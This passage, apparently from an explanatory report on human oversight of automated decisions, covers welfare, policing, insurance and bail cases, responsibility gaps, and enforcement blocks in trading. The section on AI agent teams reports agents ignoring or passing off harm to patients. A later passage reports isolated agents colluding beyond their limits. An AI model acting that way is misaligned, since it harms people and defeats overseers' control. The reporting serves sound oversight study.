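Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple sorting tool that uses no AI, applies to routine and mostly inexpensive services, and helps doctors get paid faster. It also said the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care. Patients who sued over the system make much the same allegation as ProPublica. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reported in September 2026 that Cigna was still fighting the case.

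The last point in Cigna's reply matters. A patient who receives an unexpected bill is better off than one who has to leave a nursing home before she can walk. But the reply doesn't explain what the doctors were for. If checking a claim only means comparing two codes, a computer can do it and the doctor adds nothing. If it requires medical judgement, the doctors had no time to use any. And the absence of AI is little comfort, since a lookup table can settle a decision as completely as a neural network can when nobody reads the file. (Whether insurance rules require more than a signature is a question for the section on law.)

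### Who pays for the mistake

Swedish hospitals also had a reason to like their software, which cut the number of readings by nearly half in a country short of radiologists. The researchers protected patients by deciding in advance which harm to count and then looking for it in every woman, including those who never complained. An insurer that learns of its mistakes through appeals hears mainly from patients who have the energy to appeal or relatives who can help them.

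The insurer also has less reason to look for wrong refusals. The Senate staff calculated that in 2022 an average stay in a nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, while 30 days of home visits cost about $1,900. Suppose an insurer paid those rates and sent home 100 patients who needed a facility. If 18 appealed and 17 won, the insurer would still save about $1.06 million on the other 83. If all 100 appealed and 95 won, it would save about $64,000. Most of the insurer's gain from wrong refusals therefore depends on patients not appealing. Such refusals can affect almost anyone in these plans, since KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* found that 95 per cent of members need prior approval for a nursing-facility stay.

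The Senate staff also found that some managers treated lost savings as the error to avoid. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model built to maximise approvals and concluded that it threatened profits because it approved too many requests the company thought it should refuse. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad refusals before patients received them, or to refuse the people least likely to appeal.

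The insurer's mistakes cost patients money and harm their health. After UnitedHealthcare stopped covering Gene Lokken's rehabilitation, his family paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

However, cutting a stay short is not always a mistake. UnitedHealth's lawyers point out that Congress set up Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. The Senate staff acknowledge studies, mostly with data from 2018 or earlier, in which Medicare Advantage members used less care after leaving the hospital and did as well as other patients or better. nH Predict's projections may be sensible for a typical patient but still harm patients who heal slowly.

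An insurer could find out with a trial like the Swedish one. It could randomly assign half its coordinators to set review dates with nH Predict and half to set them without it, then compare falls, readmissions and deaths among all the patients in each group over the next few months. Insurers already have most of the records they would need, but none appears to have published such a trial.

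## What happened when officials kept the final say in welfare, policing, courts and immigration?

Insurers can keep their reviewers' records private unless a court orders otherwise. Public agencies have to reveal more, through official statistics, audits and freedom-of-information requests, so there is some evidence of how often their staff override a machine's result. Job-centre staff in Poland and police officers in Spain rarely did. In the United States, researchers also tested whether officials at a child-abuse hotline and in the bail courts were right to disagree with the machine.

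### Sorting Poland's unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The software scored 24 items, eight of which, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from existing records. A counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview, choosing from fixed answers that the unemployed person could not see. About a third of people fell into the third profile, for those furthest from finding work, and job centres had nothing to offer most of them. They had no right to appeal the result.

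The counsellor saw the profile and could change it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, about one in 170, although 49.3 per cent of counsellors had done so at least once. Both figures can be true because there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, and a counsellor who profiled that many would, at the average rate, have changed one or two profiles.

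A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and an on-screen message warned that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff mostly lacked time to consider results in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions, and most interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. Those times cover filling in the form. There is no separate figure for how long counsellors spent considering the result, but they can't have had long.

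Many job centres were dissatisfied with profiling despite the low rate. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. (GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) gives the 44 per cent as a share of staff, not of job centres.) A counsellor might think a profile accurate and still find it useless, but so many dissatisfied offices are unlikely to have agreed with more than 99 profiles in 100.

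The rate also misses much of the influence counsellors had. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, but its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness. For a homeless person, one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if the main obstacle was the lack of an address, or poor job-search skills if it was hygiene. Some staff made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the software calculated. A counsellor who chooses answers to get the profile they want doesn't need to override the software, so the log records agreement.

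Polish counsellors had a good deal of discretion, but they used it mostly when entering answers. No legal rule governed how they did this, and the unemployed person could not see or correct what the counsellor had ticked. The official override had a narrower purpose. Training materials told counsellors they could change a profile when a person's attitude did not match their answers, which suggests that the ministry was at least as concerned about applicants gaming the questions as about the software misjudging people.

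Poland's government moved to abolish the system by December 2019 after a court ruling, not because of staff disagreement. The Constitutional Court had ruled against the system in 2018 because parliament, rather than the government, should have decided which data it could use.

### Police and domestic violence in Spain

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman makes a complaint, a police officer completes a form with 35 risk indicators, and the software returns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time at the lowest levels and give her an alarm button at the highest. The level also determines when the police reassess her risk, which is within 72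 hours for extreme risk and every 60 days for low risk.

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers could raise the software's risk level but not lower it, and that they kept it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas took that figure from a 2014 study, and the interior ministry has since revised the questionnaire. In 2024 officials still put acceptance at about 95 per cent, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). They may have measured it again or repeated the old number. Eticas also describes its 95 per cent figure in one place as the share of officers who left scores unchanged, which can differ from the share of cases, as the Polish figures show.

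The ministry's figures on repeat violence show a limit to what so few changes could achieve. Among women whom VioGén placed at low risk, 14 per cent later reported further harm. Suppose it places 1,000 women at that level, so that 140 are harmed again, and officers raise the level for 5 per cent, or 50. Even if officers chose only women who would be harmed again, 90 of the 140 would stay at low risk. Real officers can't choose that accurately, and many of those cases may have given them no warning. But the calculation makes it hard to call the right to raise a score a strong safeguard.

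At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. The New York Times found that, in a judicial review of 98 such killings, the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk, the levels with the least protection. Those two levels made up 87 per cent of active cases in 2021, so women at the higher levels were over-represented among those killed, which suggests that the score carries real information about danger.

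Officers may also have a practical reason not to raise a woman's risk level. VioGén's developers set the thresholds partly so that the number of women at each level would match the resources available to protect them. An officer who raises a woman's level is therefore asking for more police time than the system assigned her. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload, though it has no measurements of how long they spent on each review.

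The one-way rule has some merit because a tired or dismissive officer cannot use it to strip a woman of protection. But it also prevents anyone from correcting a needlessly high score that takes protection away from someone else. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

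### An explanation for "no" but not for "yes"

Britain's Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, which recommends the next immigration action for staff to consider. It applies fixed rules to the department's records and returns cases in order of priority. Staff then accept or reject each recommendation.

After a year of requesting documents about IPIC, the campaign group Privacy International reported in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance, so a careless acceptance is harder to undo.

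The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, handled the group's complaint about withheld documents. According to its *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance or rejection. Accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, because someone must still enter the action in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this explanation, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, not how carefully staff reviewed cases.

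The extra step adds scrutiny only if the person entering the action looks at the case again. Otherwise, they do a little more work to copy across what they have just accepted.

Explaining rejections in writing probably takes officials less time than critics think. Suppose, using invented figures, that a proper check takes four minutes, a written rejection takes another three, and five in 100 recommendations are wrong. For every 100 recommendations, a conscientious official would spend 400 minutes checking and 15 writing. An official who accepted them all unread would save nearly seven hours, almost all of it by skipping the checks, so dropping the requirement to explain rejections would hardly make rubber-stamping less attractive. The greater weakness is that officials who accept a recommendation never have to show that they checked it. Having to write an explanation can still deter an official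 who has checked and remains unsure from rejecting a recommendation, particularly if they expect a manager to read it.

The two sides also disagree about what IPIC influences. Privacy International points to training materials that mention deportations, bail conditions and the scheme for European Union citizens living in Britain. The Home Office replies that IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should take up next, not whether to grant an application or bail. Both could be right, since being pursued first matters a great deal to the person concerned.

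Computer Weekly reported a further complaint by the group, filed in August 2025, which alleges that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Neither side appears to have published an acceptance rate or a typical review time, and without those the allegation is plausible but untested. (Whether data-protection law treats such a recommendation as a decision is a matter for the section on law.)

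### When a child-abuse hotline showed the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records about the family. For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores without knowing it, as they would in an experiment with planted errors.

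De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that the tool should have displayed. That gave them a natural experiment, a useful comparison created by events outside the researchers' control. If the tool displayed a score of 18 for two calls whose correct scores were 18 and 9, screeners who simply followed the displayed score would be equally likely to order an investigation for either call.

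The officials were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had shifted after the county introduced the score, so they were using it, but they could still tell, to some extent, when it was wrong.

They could do this because they had other evidence. A screener heard the caller's allegation, which the score left out, and could look up the family's history. A high score looks odd when the allegation is minor and the family has little recorded history. The reviewers at Minab had no conflicting evidence, because the records they consulted repeated the same outdated label.

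The corrected score is itself only a prediction, so the comparison shows that screeners moved towards the result a working tool would have given, but it does not show that they protected more children. Screeners could also detect this fault by consulting good records. They would have had less chance of catching an error that came from the records themselves.

### Judges who overrode the algorithm

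American judges decide whether to release or jail defendants before trial, and in some courts an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another offence. The judge sees both the case and the algorithm's recommendation, and is free to disagree with it. These courts would be a promising place to find good oversight if it required only informed professionals who are free to disagree.

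It is difficult to check whether judges are right to override the algorithm. If a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Because different judges receive similar defendants, the people a lenient judge releases offer evidence about those a strict judge detains. The researchers could then estimate how each judge's overrides compared with the algorithm's choices.

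Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Officials' willingness to disagree was therefore a poor measure of oversight in these courts, because most disagreement made decisions worse.

The researchers found some evidence that the better judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. For example, a judge who learns that a defendant has just found a stable home may be adding new information, while a judge who gives great weight to a notorious crime that followed the defendant's last release may be double-counting something the algorithm has already included.

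### What separates judgement from routine approval

| Officials | How often they departed from the machine | Whether they were right to |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job-centre counsellors | 0.58% of profiles | Unknown |
| Spanish police using VioGén | About 5% of scores, upwards only | Unknown |
| UK immigration staff using IPIC | No known public figure | Unknown |
| Allegheny County screeners | More often when the score was wrong | Closer to the correct score |
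| American bail judges | Varied by judge | Worse than the algorithm for 90% of judges, better for 10% |

The agencies that know how often officials changed the system's recommendations do not know whether those changes were correct. In the two studies that tested whether officials were right to disagree, researchers first had to identify the wrong scores or estimate outcomes that nobody observed.

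The best-supported condition for useful discretion is that the official has relevant evidence missing from the score, or can check the score's inputs against their source. Allegheny's screeners had such evidence, and the better judges were more likely to use it. Having more information is not enough, because most judges had plenty and used it badly.

Time and the burden of disagreeing probably matter too, but the evidence is weaker. Polish staff said both made them reluctant to disagree. Yet Allegheny's screeners departed from wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's permission, which seems harder than typing a justification. Perhaps it is easier to take a doubtful case to a supervisor now than to leave a written record that a supervisor could question later, but the tasks and institutions differ in too many other ways to be sure.

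Officials also need a way to put what they know into the decision. The Polish counsellor facing a homeless man knew something important that the software didn't account for. The form had no box for it, she had only a few minutes, and the screen would show a warning if she changed the result, so she ticked "too much competition".

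## Who is responsible when a person approves what a machine proposed?

The option the Polish counsellor ticked was recorded as her own answer, although none of the options on the form was true. Similarly, an approval puts one person's name on a result that a machine and several other people mostly produced. Whether that person is responsible depends on what "responsible" means, and an invented case helps distinguish the meanings.

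A river authority's platform proposes which floodgates to open during storms. One night it proposes flooding an industrial estate to spare a town. The duty officer has ten minutes to decide, and she approves. One of the warehouses on the estate became a care home 18 months ago, and two of its residents drown.

| | What they knew | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's engineers | The software never checks how old the building register is | The authority's staff would check the buildings |
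| County planning office, which owns the register | A form reporting the care home was waiting in a backlog | Nobody used the register in emergencies |
| Analyst, who passed the proposal on for approval | The register was often out of date | The software would flag an occupied building |
| Duty officer | She would have to answer for any deaths | The software had confirmed that the estate was empty |

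All four are causally responsible if the residents would have lived had any one of them acted differently. Role responsibility means the duties of a job, such as keeping the register current or approving only safe releases of water. Moral responsibility, in the sense that justifies blame, also depends on what each person knew and could control.

Legal responsibility depends on the rule in question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some kinds of liability require only a simple causal link, while criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The authority might therefore owe compensation even if nobody had committed a crime. (The section on law deals with duties under particular statutes.)

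### Too many people to blame, or nobody

Each of the four can truthfully point to somebody else. The vendor can add that its software did not fail and that it was not responsible for the data, much as Palantir did after Minab. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) recounts her example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many programmers and executives had contributed to it that it was hard to tell which of them were responsible.

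In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias raised a different worry, that there may be nobody to blame. Normally a manufacturer tells the operator how a machine will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as described. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive, who misses a meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible.

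Human approval may not close the gap. Matthias considers it in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, and dismisses it because the software is meant for places with no pathologist. That reason doesn't apply to institutions that do put a person beside the machine. But Matthias also argues that people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them, and either condition can also prevent an approver from properly checking a proposal. The duty officer, for example, could not have searched an industrial estate in ten minutes.

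Even so, the flood is not a clear example of Matthias's gap, which depends on behaviour that nobody could predict. The platform need not have learned anything, and the engineers knew about the missing date check. Poland's job-centre software and Britain's IPIC also applied fixed rules. More often, the problem in such systems is that one person can predict an error and a different person approves the result.

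Elish argues that in practice blame often falls on the nearest operator. In a "moral crumple zone", an operator who barely controlled a system absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. No instrument directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator, and the tank they used to infer it stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

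Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At one point the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

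Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but objects to accounts that stop there. She also acknowledges that blame does not always fall on the operator. With the Therac-25 it fell on the manufacturer, partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. A few accidents and their press coverage cannot show how often crumple zones form, but they suggest that one is more likely when the harm becomes public before investigators find the cause. The duty officer made the last visible decision and the deaths would be news by morning, so a crumple zone seems more likely there than at the planning office, where the backlog might take months to come out.

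### Can everyone be answerable?

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) argues that there is usually too much responsibility, and denies that there is a responsibility gap. A person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver owes the parents an account of what he did, and it would be callous to tell them that the death had nothing to do with him.

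By this test, the engineers, the analyst and the duty officer are all answerable for the flood. So is the authority's director, who put the platform into service, gave officers ten minutes and never told them how old the register might be. Adding people does not make anyone less answerable. The officer also cannot excuse herself by saying that her deputy would have approved the same proposal. Kiener would treat the deputy as a backup cause that never operated, so the officer is still answerable and the deputy is not.

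The planning office's responsibility is harder to determine. It had a duty to keep accurate records, but less clearly a duty to prevent drownings if nobody had told it that the register helped to direct floodwater. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares a general duty to guard against its normal risks, but a data owner may not know that it is part of such a system. The authority could settle this by telling the office what the register is used for and getting it to accept the duty.

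Kiener concedes that when many people have contributed to a harm, an inquiry may be unable to question them all, but that picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The difficulty is minor with five parties but could be serious with a platform that thousands of people helped to build. Kiener suggests that it may be appropriate to start with those who bear more responsibility.

Critics can also object that people want more than answerability. If all five gave honest accounts and none proved to be at fault, the families would have an explanation but nobody to blame. Kiener replies that blame may still follow if the accounts reveal fault, and challenges critics to say why anyone would need blame if they don't. Here the accounts would reveal fault, since the engineers knew about the missing check and the analyst knew that the register ran late.

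In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher takes a third position, that some responsibility gaps are welcome and that autonomous machines help us accept them. This is most plausible when every option would harm somebody, as when an officer must flood one of two inhabited villages. It does not justify a gap in the care home case, where nobody chose to sacrifice the residents because the people deciding did not know they were there.

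### What overseers feel responsible for

An overseer can be answerable without feeling responsible. The feeling matters because it may affect how carefully people check, as Skitka's flight experiment suggested.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how support from an AI changes how responsible people feel. They analysed results from 274 people recruited online to oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten videos, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out any others as unsafe. In the first nine videos, the available actions included a correct one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at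 least one.

Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for the crash. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than any other group, while ratings did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six. The one-action group also perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. They decided faster and more accurately, as expected, since their only available action was correct. Cutting the list to four or two did not detectably improve accuracy, so in this experiment support improved performance only when it removed the choice.

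It is unclear whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. The abstract reports no change in how they judged the AI or its developer, but the detailed results show a significant difference in how the groups with one and six actions judged the AI.

A person at an approval gate has much the same choice as the one-action group had. That group rejected the proposed action in 22 of about 700 decisions, or roughly 3 per cent. The low rate doesn't show that they were careless, because the proposal was nearly always right and rejecting it would not have saved the drone.

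The result for people with more choice is more worrying. They felt more responsible even though nothing they chose in the last video could have prevented the crash. Some may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have prevented. But if people feel responsible whenever they are given options, an institution could make its staff accept responsibility by offering choices that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. A duty officer who picked one of three gates, all of which would flood the care home, might feel more responsible than one who clicked "approve", even though the residents would be no safer.

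The participants were not drone experts, and nothing real was at stake. They also judged only how responsible they, the AI and its developer were, so the experiment cannot show whom a court, an employer or a newspaper would blame.

### When AI agents leave safety to one another

The four parties in the flood each assumed that someone or something else would catch the error. Teams of AI agents can fail in a similar way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. All the agents ran the same model.

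One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

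Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the difference was about 59 percentage points, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and one and five points for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. An institution therefore can't predict how safely a team will work from how the model behaves alone, or even from how a team behaves on another task.

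Diffusion of responsibility seems to be part of the explanation. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. After the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the average gap on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to four. This does not prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign them at random. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap, and even that could be due to chance.

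Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. One was a safety lead, a coding agent assigned to make the whole system safe and allowed to change any part of it. Another was a safety document, a specification that the manager wrote and shared before dividing up the work. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points. For the sepsis task, the score is the share of cases caught, and for the news task, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

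| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The lead and document worked most reliably together. Each had uneven results alone, and the lead made no clear difference on the news task. On the sepsis task, group chat produced a large improvement with Mythos Preview and a slight decline with another model, a difference that the average does not show. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety, and neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

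All five models came from Anthropic, and the researchers chose tasks with conflicting goals. They also used a single agent's behaviour as their standard, and that behaviour may not be safe enough for a hospital.

A platform that coordinates many agents makes this failure possible when it divides up the work. In the river authority's platform, one agent might read the register, another predict where the water will go and a third rank the gates. Each could do its task correctly without any of them checking whether the buildings were empty. The experiment suggests having one agent test the complete plan, and giving it the power to change any part and a written statement of what counts as harm.

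That remedy limits the other agents by giving one agent, the safety lead, more authority. In the experiment, the lead ran on the same model as the rest of its team, so it might miss the same problems. It also cannot owe the families an explanation, as the director who relied on it would. The lead would still need oversight from a person who understood what it checked and could overrule it.

### Tracking and tracing

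Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds reliably, not by luck, to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background illustrates the difference. It could score well on its usual pictures, but it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

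The flood platform fails this condition. The duty officer's reason for flooding the estate was that nobody was there, but the platform would have made the same proposal if there had been patients in the building. It would have failed the condition even on a night when the warehouse was empty, although nobody would have noticed. How reliable a system must be is a matter of judgement, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the threshold should be reasonable for the purpose.

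Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case very like the flood, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. No one person meets both requirements, so they conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

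This account and Kiener's mostly concern different times, so they conflict less than they seem to. Several people owe the families an explanation after the flood, even though nobody beforehand both knew about the weakness and saw it as theirs to deal with. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, and is not just a way to find someone to blame.

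Naming a responsible person is therefore not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that a manager who neither understands a system nor can change it fails the tracing condition, even if the organisation chart names that manager as responsible. Its example is an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national digital identity system. When the shop denied someone food, no identifiable person was effectively responsible.

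A person can also be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is still responsible for deciding to drink and drive. If the duty officer had skipped a briefing on the register in the spring, she would bear some responsibility for what she didn't know that night. If the authority never offered a briefing, the responsibility would lie with people higher up in the authority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users should check whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers should not make this unduly difficult. A warning about the register deep in a manual would hardly meet the designers' obligation.

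A system can meet both conditions and still be harmful. An insurer's software could track its managers' wish to shorten hospital stays, and the managers could understand exactly what it did and accept that others would hold them responsible. They would then have meaningful control over the software, and patients would know who was responsible for the harm.

Meeting one condition does not guarantee that the other is met. Suppose the vendor had told the duty officer that the register might be years out of date. She would have understood both the system's weakness and her own responsibility, which would have met the tracing condition. But the platform would still have proposed flooding the care home, and she would still have had ten minutes to find out who was inside.

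## Can the platform itself stop the machines it directs?

A controller that blocked the floodgate from opening onto land nobody had inspected in the past year might have saved the care home's residents, whatever the duty officer approved. Such a controller can only block an opening, and cannot propose a flood or open a gate on its own initiative. An orchestration platform can likewise have the power to stop the actions of the machines it directs, without any right to start one.

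A platform that can only raise objections can advise machines, as it advises people, but cannot stop them. For example, the checks that Palantir added to Maven after Minab flag doubtful intelligence, but it is not public whether they can withhold a target.

A controller that can only veto still has power over the outcome. If it vetoed every gate except one, it would in effect choose that gate, and if it vetoed them all, the town might flood. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the controller may veto and who can override it.

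### Warnings and blocks

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London tried to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed the value into the wrong box and created an order for $444 billion. The order system showed 711 messages in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible unless the trader scrolled down, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 of the messages were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss without reading, and this trader dismissed them all.

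| What happened to the order | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped it | $248bn |
| Blocks in the trading system stopped it | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended it during the selling | $163bn |
| It was still running when the trader cancelled | $25bn |
| It sold | $1.4bn |

Automated controls stopped or suspended about 94 per cent of the order, but the soft blocks and the staff who monitored trading stopped none of it. One desk, covering for absent colleagues, did not pass on 284 alerts, and another team emailed about the problem about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The sale also stayed small because the trading software was spreading the order over the day, which gave the trader time to notice. Citigroup still lost $48 million, and several European share indices briefly fell.

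Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important block, a cap on the value of the whole basket. The New York desk had used such a cap since 2013. The order system capped each share order at $2 billion, but the basket contained 349 shares, so the average order was only about $1.3 billion, below that limit.

### What makes a block hard to get round

In computer security, a reference monitor is an enforcement point that machines cannot evade. The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. Every action must pass through the monitor, the programs it checks must not be able to alter it, and it must be simple enough for someone to verify that it works.

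Each requirement excludes some common arrangements. A payment gate does not limit an agent that also has the password to the bank account. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that the gate is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. A spending limit also fails if the agent can edit it. An engineer can test a rule that refuses payments above $500,000, but cannot test everything a language model might do when asked whether a payment looks sensible.

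Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared today's coding agents with a checklist of 116 mechanisms from textbooks on operating systems, the software that keeps programs on a computer from interfering with one another. Only 11 carried over to the agents intact, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. An agent may not need every mechanism, so the count does not measure danger. They also found that written instructions, which many developers use to tell an agent what not to do, meet none of the three requirements. Only the model itself checks whether it is following the instructions, and other text it reads can change how it behaves.

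Isolation can also fail. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and that many had acted together outside their limits.

A well-designed gate may protect very little if an institution installs it badly. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for high-risk AI actions, separates the model that proposes an action from the authority that releases it. But its "deployment assumption" is that no other route to the action exists, and ensuring this, the hardest part, is left to whoever installs the system.

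### Compulsory blocks in the stock market

American stockbrokers have had to install blocks of this kind since 2011, under a 2010 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker with direct access to a market to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside sensible limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

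These provisions roughly match Anderson's requirements. A customer's trading program cannot raise its own limit if only the broker controls the limit. However, the annual review is a much weaker requirement than verification, and the rule does not stop a broker from setting its limits badly.

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had been subject to the rule for a year when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to market. A technician missed one server, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once activated the old code, so orders with that signal started the old code on the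 missed server. The old code should have stopped buying or selling once an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter it depended on and had not retested the code.

The server kept sending orders for shares the customers already had. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router, but the router created the fault. An orchestration platform has the same weakness if it checks the instructions it gives an agent but not what the agent then does. The people watching at Knight also had no effective way to block the orders. The firm's main risk monitor showed senior staff a huge position building up, but it was not connected to the orders, raised no automatic alert and did not show the limits. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails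 mentioning the fault, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, which activated the old code on those as well.

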